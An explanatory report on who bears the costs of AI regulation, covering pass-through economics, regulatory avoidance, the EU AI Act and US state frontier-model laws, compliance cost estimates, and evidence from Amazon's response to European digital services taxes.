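# Who bears the burden of AI regulation once firms restructure around it

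## What does it mean for a rule's burden to fall on someone?

The incidence of a rule is who ends up worse off because of it, and by how much. Economists have studied the incidence of taxes for more than a century, and the same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have begun to require companies that train and sell AI models to do such things as test for safety, publish reports and undergo outside audits. There are also proposals to tax AI or to charge employers who replace staff with it. Each measure places an obligation on a particular party, often the developer (the company that trains the model). The developer may then raise its prices, hold down pay, drop a product, or rearrange its affairs so that the rule no longer applies to it. Each of these responses shifts some or all of the cost to someone else.

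The statutory burden of a rule is the legal duty to comply or pay. Its economic incidence is the loss that people suffer once prices, wages and behaviour have adjusted. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Tax Incidence*, illustrate the difference with the American payroll tax, which the law divides equally between employers and employees. They report that the standard view among economists is that employees bear all of it, because employers pay lower wages than they otherwise would. But Benzarti (2024), in *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, reviews two decades of studies and finds that firms may bear most of the employer's half, probably because staff would resent unequal pay for equally productive work.

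### Who can end up paying

A rule's burden can fall on a firm's owners through lower profits and a lower share price, on its staff through smaller raises or lost jobs, on its customers through higher prices or a worse product, and on its suppliers (for an AI developer, the sellers of chips and data-centre capacity) through fewer orders. Economists say a cost is passed forward when it falls on customers, and backward when it falls on those who supply the firm with work, goods or money.

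Economists can sometimes measure how a burden is shared. When France cut value-added tax on sit-down restaurants by nine percentage points, the government wanted firms, workers and consumers to split the gain equally. According to Benzarti, restaurant owners kept about 55% of it and consumers got about 13%, with the rest going to staff and suppliers. These are shares of a gain, but an economist would trace a cost in the same way.

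A rule can also hurt or help a firm's competitors. Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019) recounts that Amazon avoided sales tax for its first fifteen years, which gave it a price advantage of 8 to 10% over local shops. Shops that collected the tax bore a cost of Amazon's arrangement. Other rules have helped established firms. Fullerton's *Six Distributional Effects of Environmental Policy* (2010) describes a 1973 court ruling that led to stricter air-quality standards for new smelters only. Share prices of existing copper, lead and zinc smelters rose abnormally, presumably because investors expected fewer new competitors.

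Some of the people who pay may live in another country. Several European states levy a digital services tax on large platforms' gross revenue from local users, and officials on both sides of the Atlantic seem to assume that American shareholders bear it. *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* (EconoFact, 2025) treats that as an open question, since European advertisers and shoppers may be paying instead.

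### A charge on every unit sold

The simplest case is a charge on each unit of something that many sellers offer in a competitive market, where no single seller can set the price. The split depends on two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought or supplied when the price changes by one percent. (Demand elasticities are negative, since people buy less when prices rise; the formulas below use the size and drop the sign.)

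Take a product that sells for $100 and add a charge of $1 a unit. Let r stand for the part of that dollar that shows up in the buyer's price. This is the pass-through rate: how much a price rises for each dollar of added cost per unit. Buyers now pay r dollars more, and sellers keep 1 − r dollars less. Because the price began at $100, a dollar is also one percent, so buyers cut their purchases by (demand elasticity × r) percent and sellers cut their output by (supply elasticity × (1 − r)) percent. The market settles when the two cuts match:

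demand elasticity × r = supply elasticity × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the buyer's share:

r = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, r is 2/3, so buyers bear 67 cents of the dollar and sellers bear 33. The side that responds more to price bears less, and here sellers are twice as responsive as buyers. Buyers pay $100.67 and purchase 0.67% less, while sellers keep $99.67 and also offer 0.67% less.

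The result is the same whoever hands the dollar to the government. If the law made buyers send it in, they would pay sellers $99.67 and the government $1, leaving everyone as well off as when sellers send it in. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, credit the point to the nineteenth-century writer Jenkin. It fails in some real markets. Benzarti cites studies in which it matters who pays, because one side can cheat more easily or because buyers overlook a tax that the price tag leaves out.

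The formula also assumes that the charge applies to every seller. If only one firm in a competitive market faces it, that firm can pass on none of it, because its customers will buy from the others. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, emphasizes this distinction between industry-wide and firm-specific costs. It matters for AI because a rule may apply only to the largest developers and not to their competitors.

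### Sellers with market power

Few companies can train the most capable AI models, so the competitive formula is only a starting point. Suppose a single company sells a subscription that costs it $20 a year per subscriber, however many it has. Demand is a straight line, with a yearly price of P dollars attracting (100 − P) thousand subscribers. Yearly profit in thousands of dollars is (P − 20) × (100 − P), which is largest at a price of $60, halfway between the unit cost of $20 and the $100 at which nobody subscribes. At that price, the company has 40,000 subscribers and earns $1.6 million a year.

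If the cost of each subscription rises by $1, the most profitable price is halfway between $21 and $100, or $60.50. The pass-through rate is 50 cents on the dollar, as it would be for any straight-line demand and any constant unit cost.

The seller bears about twice as much of the burden as its subscribers, even though it passes on only half of the charge. Weyl and Fabinger show that this happens because a monopolist has already cut its sales below the competitive level, and the charge cuts them further. In the example, the government collects $39,500. The seller's profit falls by $39,750, slightly more than the revenue collected, and subscribers lose about another $19,900 through the higher price and the forgone subscriptions. The pass-through rate of one half is the ratio of the subscribers' loss to the seller's.

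Change the shape of demand and the answer changes a great deal. Suppose that a one percent price rise always loses three percent of sales, at every price. The seller's best price is then a fixed multiple of its unit cost:

price = [elasticity / (elasticity − 1)] × (unit cost + charge)

With an elasticity of 3, the price is 1.5 times the unit cost, so a $1 charge on each unit raises the price by $1.50. If the unit cost rises from $20 to $21, the price rises from $30 to $31.50. Sales then fall by nearly 14%, so profit falls by about 9% even though the seller earns more on each sale.

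The reason is how many customers the seller loses with each further price increase. RBB Economics imagine a monopolist working out how much output it must give up to pass on some of the cost. If demand is a straight line, every extra dollar drives away another thousand subscribers while fewer remain to pay the higher price, so raising the price soon stops being worthwhile. Under constant elasticity, each further dollar drives away fewer subscribers. A seller with 40,000 subscribers at $30 loses roughly 4,000 of them with the next dollar. At $60 it has only 5,000 left, and the next dollar drives away about 250, because the people still subscribing value the service highly.

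Which demand curve fits AI products is an empirical question. Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through tends to be high for products whose value differs widely between buyers, and low for products that save everyone about the same amount. Pass-through might therefore be high for a general-purpose model sold to both hobbyists and law firms, and low for a transcription tool. It can also exceed 100%. When the US federal cigarette tax rose by 8 cents a pack in 1983, the price rose by 16 cents, according to a study that Fullerton and Metcalf cite. They also warn that assuming straight-line or constant-elasticity demand for a monopolist builds in the answer about pass-through.

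The pass-through rate also depends on the number of sellers. If identical firms with constant unit costs each choose how much to sell, and demand is a straight line, the formula in Fullerton and Metcalf reduces to N/(N + 1), where N is the number of firms. One firm passes on 50 cents of each dollar of added cost, three pass on 75 cents, and ten pass on about 91 cents. The rates multiply along a supply chain. If a developer passes on 75% of a charge to a downstream company (one that builds on a model another company trained), and that company passes on 50% of its own cost increase, the final customer pays 37.5 cents of each dollar charged.

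A charge on revenue works differently from a charge per unit. In a simplified EconoFact example, Facebook earns $3 billion from British advertisers at its profit-maximising price, and serving one more advertisement costs nothing. A 2% tax costs the owners $60 million and leaves the best price unchanged, because the price that maximises revenue also maximises 98% of it. When serving a customer costs something, the firm passes on part of the tax through a higher price. In the straight-line subscription example, a 2% revenue tax takes about $1.20 per subscription but raises the best price by only 20 cents. Every answer from an AI model uses computing power, so AI companies are somewhat further from the zero-cost case than a social network is.

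These formulas describe smooth adjustment, but real prices adjust less smoothly. Benzarti finds that increases in value-added tax mostly fall on consumers while cuts mostly benefit firms, an asymmetry that sometimes lasts a decade or more. If AI companies behave the same way, repealing a costly rule may not bring prices back down. Sellers also like round prices. *Focal pricing constraints and pass through of input cost changes* (2025) cites work on spirits in which such rigidities made the incidence of taxes vary widely, and the same could happen with AI subscriptions sold at a round monthly price.

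### Costs that do not grow with sales

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed. An audit or a safety report costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Suppose the single subscription seller, still facing straight-line demand, must buy an audit for $500,000 a year.

| Price | Subscribers | Profit before the audit | Profit after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
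| $59 | 41,000 | $1,599,000 | $1,099,000 |
| $60 | 40,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,100,000 |
| $61 | 39,000 | $1,599,000 | $1,099,000 |

The audit lowers profit by the same amount in every row, so $60 is still the best price and the owners bear the whole $500,000. Charging $61 to recover the money would lose them a further $1,000. Compass Lexecon (2022), an economics consultancy, quotes similar European Commission guidance for cartel cases, which is that buyers are less likely to pass on an overcharge for something that is a fixed cost to them. The rule of thumb has exceptions, and RBB Economics advise checking it case by case.

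The biggest exception comes when the fixed cost exceeds what a firm can earn, because the cost can then reach customers indirectly by driving out a competitor. If two identical sellers in the subscription market each choose how many subscriptions to offer, the price settles at about $46.67 and each earns about $711,000. If a new rule then imposes a yearly duty that costs each of them $750,000, both would lose money by staying, so one leaves. The survivor raises its price to $60 and earns $850,000 after paying for the duty, more than it earned before the rule. Subscribers together lose about $622,000 a year, and the owners of the departed firm lose their business.

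Customers also bear a rule's burden when it keeps a firm from entering the market and prices stay higher than they would have been with more competition. This burden is less visible because prices don't rise. A duty that applies to each model separately may also lead a developer to release fewer models, which leaves customers with less choice.

### Rearranging instead of complying

Instead of obeying the rule and adjusting its prices, or leaving the market, a firm may restructure, which means changing its contracts, products, corporate form or location so that the rule stops applying. If complying would cost $10 million and restructuring would cost $4 million, the firm saves $6 million by restructuring. Pollman quotes the legal scholar Victor Fleischer as saying that such planning is perfectly rational as long as the savings exceed the added transaction costs.

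The $4 million is waste, because it pays for lawyers, duplicate systems or a less convenient way of working, none of which anyone wanted for its own sake. If the rule was a tax, the public also loses $10 million of revenue, of which the firm keeps $6 million and spends $4 million on avoiding the tax.

If the rule was a safety duty, the loss takes another form, because the people it protected bear the risk again when a firm restructures to escape it. Fullerton observes of climate policy that the people who benefit from protection are exactly those who would otherwise bear the harm. This returned risk is part of the rule's burden, although nobody is billed for it. Suppose compliance would prevent harm worth $15 million on average. The total cost to everyone is $10 million if the firm complies and $19 million if it restructures, with $4 million falling on the firm and $15 million on the people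 the rule was meant to protect. With no rule, the total would have been $15 million, so a rule that firms escape can be worse than none.

Restructuring can also cost society less than compliance. If compliance prevents only $3 million of harm, it costs society $10 million, while restructuring costs $7 million in waste and returned risk combined. Some legal scholars defend avoidance on related grounds. Pollman cites Kristelia García's argument that it can spur innovation or alert legislators that similar businesses face different rules. Whether avoidance does damage therefore depends on whether the rule was worth obeying, which is often disputed.

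Restructuring also changes who pays the ordinary costs. Firms would have passed part of a per-unit charge on to customers. A one-off reorganisation is a fixed cost, so prices need not change, and looking only at prices would show no burden on anyone outside the firm. The risk that restructuring returns to people outside the firm is harder to measure. For floods, house prices give an estimate. Fullerton cites a summary of American studies in which an extra one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of flooding lowers a home's value by 0.6%. There is no comparable price for the risk that an AI system wrongly rejects someone for a job or a loan, so any dollar figure for it will be rough.

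### Avoidance, evasion and arbitrage

Avoidance means lawfully rearranging one's affairs to escape a rule, while evasion means breaking the rule and concealing the violation. The line between them is not always clear, and the legal scholar Leo Katz calls conduct that might fall on either side "avoision." Regulatory arbitrage is avoidance that exploits a difference between two rules, categories or jurisdictions.

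Pollman's examples show how little the underlying business needs to change. Before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Those users kept the same service under weaker privacy law, a plain example of returned risk. This was arbitrage between jurisdictions, but firms can also arbitrage between legal categories without leaving the country. Uber and other platform companies organise their affairs so that their workers do not count as employees, and the internet radio service Pandora bought a broadcast station to qualify for lower music royalties.

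Pollman asks why companies do not exploit more of these gaps, given how many exist. Part of her answer is that the public may turn against a firm that does, which makes its other business more costly. She adds that laws come bundled with one another and with investors, skilled staff and customers, so a firm can seldom choose one law without taking the rest of the bundle. In the earlier example, these constraints make rearranging more expensive. If moving abroad to escape the rule would cost the firm $4 million in fees and another $7 million in lost staff and sales, it will stay and spend the $10 million on complying.

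What a firm would have to rearrange depends on the rule's trigger, the fact that brings a firm or model under the rule. A compute trigger applies when training a model takes more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to measure training. A use trigger applies when a company sells or deploys AI for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants, or to customers in a particular place. A job-loss trigger applies when an employer cuts more than a set number of jobs or, in some proposals, cuts them because AI has taken over the work.

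Numerical triggers tend to create a notch, a point where crossing a line by a little raises a firm's costs by a lot. A developer whose planned training run would exceed a compute threshold by one percent faces the whole $10 million, but trimming the run to stay under the threshold may cost almost nothing. When many firms make that calculation, an unusual number end up just below the line. Economists call this bunching and read it as a sign of avoidance. Firms may also respond with leakage, moving the regulated activity to a place or company that the rule does not reach.

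## Which AI rules are in force, what triggers them and what do they cost?

Some rules in the European Union's AI Act are triggered by the compute used to train a model, and others by how an AI system is used. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that applies to developers of the models trained with the most compute. None of these laws is triggered by job losses. The table gives their main terms as of December 2026.

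| Law and start date | Trigger | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Training above 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | The model's provider | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
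| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products) | Sale or use for a listed purpose, such as hiring | The system's provider and the organisation using it | Manage risks, document the system, run a quality system, assess conformity before sale, keep humans in oversight | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Training above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million of yearly revenue | The developer | All: transparency report for each model, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework | $1 million per violation |
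| New York, RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | The same two lines, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The developer | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also registration and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 (1 January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028) | The same two lines, for models developed, deployed or operating in Illinois | The developer | As in New York. Large: also a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

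### What the laws require

In EU terms, a provider is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. A provider whose general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) passes 10^25 FLOP in training can still try to persuade the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the Union. The American thresholds are ten times higher. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) explains why lawmakers like such thresholds. When experts proposed 10^26 FLOP in 2023, a training run of that size cost roughly $100 million, so any developer above the threshold could afford to comply. As computing gets cheaper, passing the threshold becomes a weaker sign each year that a developer can afford compliance.

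The EU's high-risk rules cover AI used in areas such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Delays in writing technical standards contributed to the postponement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The new dates come with a grace period that favours early sellers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the start date can keep selling that model without new duties as long as its design stays the same. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design therefore avoids costs that a competitor launching a similar tool in January 2028 must bear. Orrick notes that systems used by public authorities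 are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

The three state laws share nearly identical definitions. A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates (companies under common control), had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The laws define this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

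The state laws differ only slightly, but some of the differences cost firms money. SB 53 has a whistleblower provision that New York's law lacks. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for staff to report safety concerns, and a whistleblower who wins in court can recover attorneys' fees, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

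New York's law places no duties on companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model, because they are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These companies could still pay part of the compliance cost through the price of the model. Under the EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, an organisation that uses a hiring system also has duties.

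The penalties differ far more than the duties do. In March 2026 New York's legislature cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The limit for a first violation is now $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one can cost up to $3 million, where the original figure was $30 million. For a company with $50 billion of yearly revenue, $3 million is 0.006% of revenue, while the EU's 3% maximum would be $1.5 billion. The EU maximum rises to 7% of revenue or €35 million for uses that the AI Act bans, which since 2 December 2026 have included generating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. For smaller firms, the EU maximum is the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount.

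A developer worried about state penalties has a reason to promise less in its safety framework, because doing so can reduce its exposure. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* notes that those commitments are legally binding under SB 53. New York's attorney general can likewise seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework.

The state laws may also face a federal challenge. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the New York and California laws as prime targets. Congress has debated frontier AI rules but has enacted none.

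### Estimates of the bill

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that documentation for a high-risk system would cost €20,000 to €30,000 and a quality management system about €330,000. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) cites both numbers. These estimates predate the final Act and its July 2026 amendments, which let firms with up to 750 employees use simplified documents previously available only to smaller firms. A company can reuse much of its quality management system across products, so a second high-risk system should cost less than the first.

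The Future Society, a non-profit that was pressing for stricter rules, estimated three costs for the developer of a general-purpose model. It assumed internal testing would take five extra staff three months at San Francisco salaries, or about €362,500, with a third more time for each tenfold increase in training compute. It put outside evaluation at about €101,000 for the smallest model in its range, based on expert interviews and comparisons with industries such as cars and medical devices. For documentation and quality management, it used a flat €360,000, adapted from the Commission's 2021 figures.

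| Training compute | Investment to build the model | Added compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in compute raises the compliance cost by about 70%, because much of the work is the same for any model. The percentages look tiny partly because The Future Society counted the full price of buying the chips as investment, although a developer can use the same chips for many models. The same compliance bill would be about 1.5% of the $100 million training cost that O'Keefe and Frazier report for 10^26 FLOP, which is still small but about twenty times the published share.

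Other choices also affect the estimate. The Future Society priced the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding text then under negotiation, and used high salaries, both of which raise the estimate. It lowered the estimate by leaving out safety work that developers were already doing, on the grounds that the law did not cause it. It also could not price the standards for the new duties, which did not exist yet.

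There is less evidence on the state laws, and most of it is lawyers' judgement. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until audits begin in 2028. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster describes building a baseline that meets 90% of a company's obligations under all the laws, then adding local measures for the rest. The same article calls the safety framework probably the most imposing duty. On this account, the first state law cost developers the most and each later one has added relatively little.

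Under the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from developers of the largest models, but it never took effect. The bureau estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total for the companies affected, of which there were at most 15. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, works this out as 333 hours per company. At $100 an hour, roughly the wage that California's economists used for lawyers, that is about $33,000 a year. Trade groups told the bureau that its estimate was far too low, and the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed $570,000 to $815,500. Even $815,500 would be less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

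### California's estimate for automated decisions

The most detailed American estimate concerns a use rule. California proposed that businesses assess the privacy risks of handling personal data, tell people when software will make a significant decision about them (on a loan or a job, for example) and let them opt out. For the official impact assessment, state-commissioned economists talked to people in the industry and assumed that a business would need 120 hours for its first risk assessment, or $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. For automated decisions they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming, or $21,874 to $32,810, based largely on their own judgement of how this work compared with the rest.

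The economists did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would be subject to the provisions on risk assessments and automated decisions. They calculated the cost if 25%, 50% or 100% were, and averaged the three results. They estimated first-year costs of $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions, and expected each later year to cost 15% to 30% as much.

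Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, objects to the averaging. He argues that the headline figure for a rule meant for every business should count every business, which raises the first-year cost of risk assessments from $207 million to $354 million. He also doubts that small firms will do the work in-house. If they hire a consultant at $148 an hour, the same 120 hours cost $17,760. Both objections are reasonable, though the second probably applies to only some of the businesses.

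Rinehart's ten-year totals are much less reliable. Discounting the official figures at the 2% rate he uses gives about $450 million to $700 million for risk assessments and $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion for automated decisions. He reports ten times as much, $4 billion to $7 billion and $18 billion to $28 billion. His other ten-year totals, which run as high as $210 billion, appear to be too large by the same factor. If every business is counted at official wages, the corrected total for automated decisions would be roughly $3 billion to $5 billion over the decade.

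Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first year of risk assessments, several times the official 120, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. The chatbots had no company records to work from, so their answers are weak evidence that the state was wrong. But official paperwork estimates have a poor record. In a 2018 review of 200 federal estimates, the Government Accountability Office found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

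### Fixed, per-model and per-use costs

A cost that grows with sales tends to raise prices, while a fixed cost tends to come out of profit unless it drives a firm out of the market. Most of the costs the state laws impose are fixed, because the work they require doesn't grow with the number of customers. A large developer has to write a safety framework, review it each year, keep an incident-reporting system running and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. In New York and Illinois it must also register.

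The Illinois audit will also be a fixed cost, and it may be expensive at first. The auditor needs expertise in frontier model safety and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify in the short term. Scarce auditors can charge more, so some of what developers spend on the audit could become extra profit for the auditors.

Large developers also pay for their own supervision in New York. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Department of Financial Services must charge them "pro rata shares" of everything it spends on administering the law, including indirect costs. The provision does not specify whether shares are based on revenue or some other measure. Suppose the new office spends $10 million a year and ten developers split this equally, paying $1 million each. If one of them restructures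 so that the law no longer applies to it, the other nine pay about $1.11 million each. A developer that fails to pay can owe $1,000 a day on top of its share. Illinois will charge similar fees, while the EU's AI Office can reclaim its costs only where it has established a breach.

Developers pay per-model costs each time they release something new. These costs include the transparency report, most of the testing in The Future Society's estimate, and the documentation for each high-risk system in the EU. Testing costs more than the report, which should cost little because New York accepts a system card, the description of a model's abilities and risks that many developers already publish at release.

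The frontier laws impose almost no per-use costs, since none charges a developer for each query or customer. Rules on how AI is used create such costs more often. If a bank must have a person oversee an automated lending system, its staff costs grow with the number of applications. If applicants can opt out of an automated decision, the bank may need employees to handle their cases by hand. California's cost estimate for automated decisions is based on programmers' hours, so it omits this staff time, which is the cost most likely to raise prices for customers.

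A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A compliance programme costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a developer with $50 billion in revenue and 8.3% at one with $600 million. The state laws place both developers in the heavier tier. To spend the same share as the larger developer, the smaller one would have to run its programme on $600,000 a year, which would pay for about three compliance officers in San Francisco, based on The Future Society's figures.

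The $50 million is an assumption, and a high one compared with the published estimates. At €1.4 million per model, a developer could release ten large models a year for €14 million. But compliance departments can grow very large in industries that regulators have supervised for decades. O'Keefe and Frazier cite HSBC's estimate from about a decade ago that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year on preventing financial crime, a quarter of the operating budget of its American business. The comparison is somewhat relevant to New York, where the legislature assigned oversight of the RAISE Act to the state's financial regulator. Vivek Mohan, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that this choice brings a supervisory mindset much closer to a banking regulator's.

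### Could AI do the compliance work?

All of these estimates are based on the cost of human labour, but AI may soon do much of the work. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, argue that future AI systems will handle many compliance tasks cheaply. An AI system could test another model for dangerous abilities, compile the results into a transparency report, watch for incidents, track changes in the law and write to the regulator. Some developers already use AI models to search for flaws in other models. If the rules stay the same, the cost of meeting them should fall.

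The legal scholar Paul Ohm expects AI to bring compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier think more of the cost will remain. Some safety tests need people to probe a model by hand, and an AI system that works only on computers cannot guard a data centre. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), automation does not shorten the wait. The Illinois audit also has a minimum cost, because the developer must pay an independent firm and a lead auditor must sign the report. New York's charge for the regulator's expenses also remains even if the developer becomes more efficient, though it might shrink if the regulator automated its own work.

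Savings would help smaller developers most, relative to their size. If AI cut the $50 million programme to $10 million, the burden would fall from 8.3% to 1.7% of revenue for the company with $600 million of revenue, and from 0.1% to 0.02% for its larger rival. This assumes that both can buy the same tools at the same price. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that if only a few vendors sell approved tools, they could charge high prices and limit the benefits to richer firms. In that case, part of developers' compliance spending would become vendors' profit, and the burden would not get much smaller.

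A rule may take effect before the tools that make compliance cheap are ready, so O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", which delay a rule until compliance is largely automatic. Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports, without permission, a model that helps untrained people engineer pathogens. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models with error rates of no more than 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model. They acknowledge that models could gain this harmful ability before the test is ready. Until the rule took effect, the people it was meant to protect would bear the risk. They also concede that officials would find it hard to measure how much a tool saves a regulated company.

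The European Commission proposed a similar idea in November 2025. The high-risk duties would start once it had confirmed that technical standards and compliance tools were available, or on a final deadline if they were not. Cuatrecasas reports that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both rejected this and insisted on fixed dates. Providers of hiring systems can therefore plan for 2 December 2027, but they will have to pay for compliance from that day even if the tools are late.

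## Do technology companies pass such costs on to customers?

The closest existing test of this question is the digital services tax that several European countries levy. Like the heavier duties in the state AI laws, it applies only to very large companies. France, Italy and Spain charge 3% and the UK charges 2%, and only companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million (£500 million in the UK) owe the tax. France, Spain and the UK also set a smaller threshold for local revenue; Italy removed its own in its 2025 budget law. Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) note in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that 18 business groups paid the British tax in 2020–21 and five of them paid about 90% of it.

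A digital services tax is an imperfect comparison for AI regulation because it grows with every sale, while most of the costs of the state AI laws are fixed. The tax is a better guide to rules that add a cost for each customer, or to a tax on tokens (the units of text by which developers bill AI use), than to the cost of writing a safety framework.

People disagree about who bears the cost of digital services taxes. The industry group CCIA, in *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026), puts the British tax at $1.25 billion in 2025 and the French one at $875 million, and asserts that American companies have overwhelmingly borne the cost. But those figures are the statutory burden, the amounts companies handed over, and don't show how much they passed on. A French forecast cited by Hebous and colleagues, made before the tax began, put 55% of the burden on consumers, 40% on businesses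 that use the platforms and only 5% on the large internet companies.

### What Amazon charged its sellers

Other businesses make more than two thirds of the sales on Amazon's site. They pay Amazon a referral fee, usually around 15% of the price, and many also pay it to store, pack and deliver their goods. The digital services taxes apply to these fees but not to goods that Amazon sells itself.

*Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) calculates monthly fees for 180 combinations of product type, packaging, size and weight in each of five countries, using the 14 price lists for storage and delivery that Amazon published between December 2017 and February 2022. France, Italy, Spain and the UK all began collecting a tax between January 2020 and January 2021, while Germany never did. The paper compares the change in fees after each tax began with the change over the same months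 in countries that did not yet have one. Fees in the two groups had moved together before the taxes began, which makes the comparison more credible.

| Country | Tax rate | Rise in seller fees | Rise in shoppers' prices | Extra paid by shoppers per €1 or £1 of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2% | 6.8% | 1.7% | £1.32 to £2.73 |
| France | 3% | 2.5% | 2.2% | €1.08 to €2.27 |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% | 2.6% | €1.71 to €2.71 |
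| Italy | 3% | 1.6% (could be zero) | 0.8% | €0.16 to €1.07 |

The headline finding of Langenmayr and Muddasani's 2025 paper was that Amazon had raised its fees by about half the tax on average. The 2026 version instead emphasizes a rise of roughly the full tax in most countries. The one-half figure comes from a calculation that pools all the countries and gives more weight to fees that apply to more products. In that calculation, each percentage point of tax was associated with a 0.5% rise in fees. Without the weights, the rise was about 1%, or full pass-through, because Amazon had raised its less common fees by more. The separate estimates for France, Spain and the UK were also close to the full tax or above it.

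The new headline therefore matches results already in the 2025 draft. It probably reflects a different choice of main estimate rather than a new finding about Amazon. The lower figure still matters because most sellers pay the common fees.

The British estimate looks too high to reflect the tax alone. Amazon announced a 2% increase in its UK fees, according to ITPro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax*, so the other 4.8 percentage points probably come from unrelated fee rises around the same time. The French estimate may also be imprecise. Tax Notes reported Amazon's plan to raise French seller fees when the tax became law in 2019, more than a year before the start date Langenmayr and Muddasani use for the tax.

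Italy is the exception. Amazon had less than 17.8% of the Italian market in 2020, compared with 22.4% in Spain, and Italy was the only one of the four countries where the number of sellers rose significantly after the tax. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that Amazon absorbed much of the Italian tax to attract sellers in a market where it was weaker.

### What shoppers paid

Langenmayr and Muddasani compared the prices of identical products sold by Amazon and by independent sellers who used Amazon's warehouses. The tax applied only to the independent sellers' fees. Over the twelve months after each tax began, the independent sellers' prices rose relative to Amazon's in all four countries.

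The price rises were small, but they exceeded the tax. On a typical French item costing a little over €20, the tax was about 23 cents, while the price before value-added tax rose by 25 to 53 cents. Sellers may have rounded up to prices ending in .49 or .99, and Amazon may have raised other fees that it does not publish. The ratios of price rise to tax also depend on the assumption that every seller paid a 15% referral fee. If Amazon raised its own prices to match its sellers', the true effect on shoppers was larger than the estimate.

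Books provide a check on this result, because French, Spanish and Italian law limits how far shops can change the price of new ones. If the tax caused the price rises, book prices in those countries should have stayed still. They barely moved in Spain, but in France they fell by almost 4% relative to Amazon's, which the tax can't explain, and in Italy they rose as much as other prices did. Something besides the tax was evidently moving prices, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

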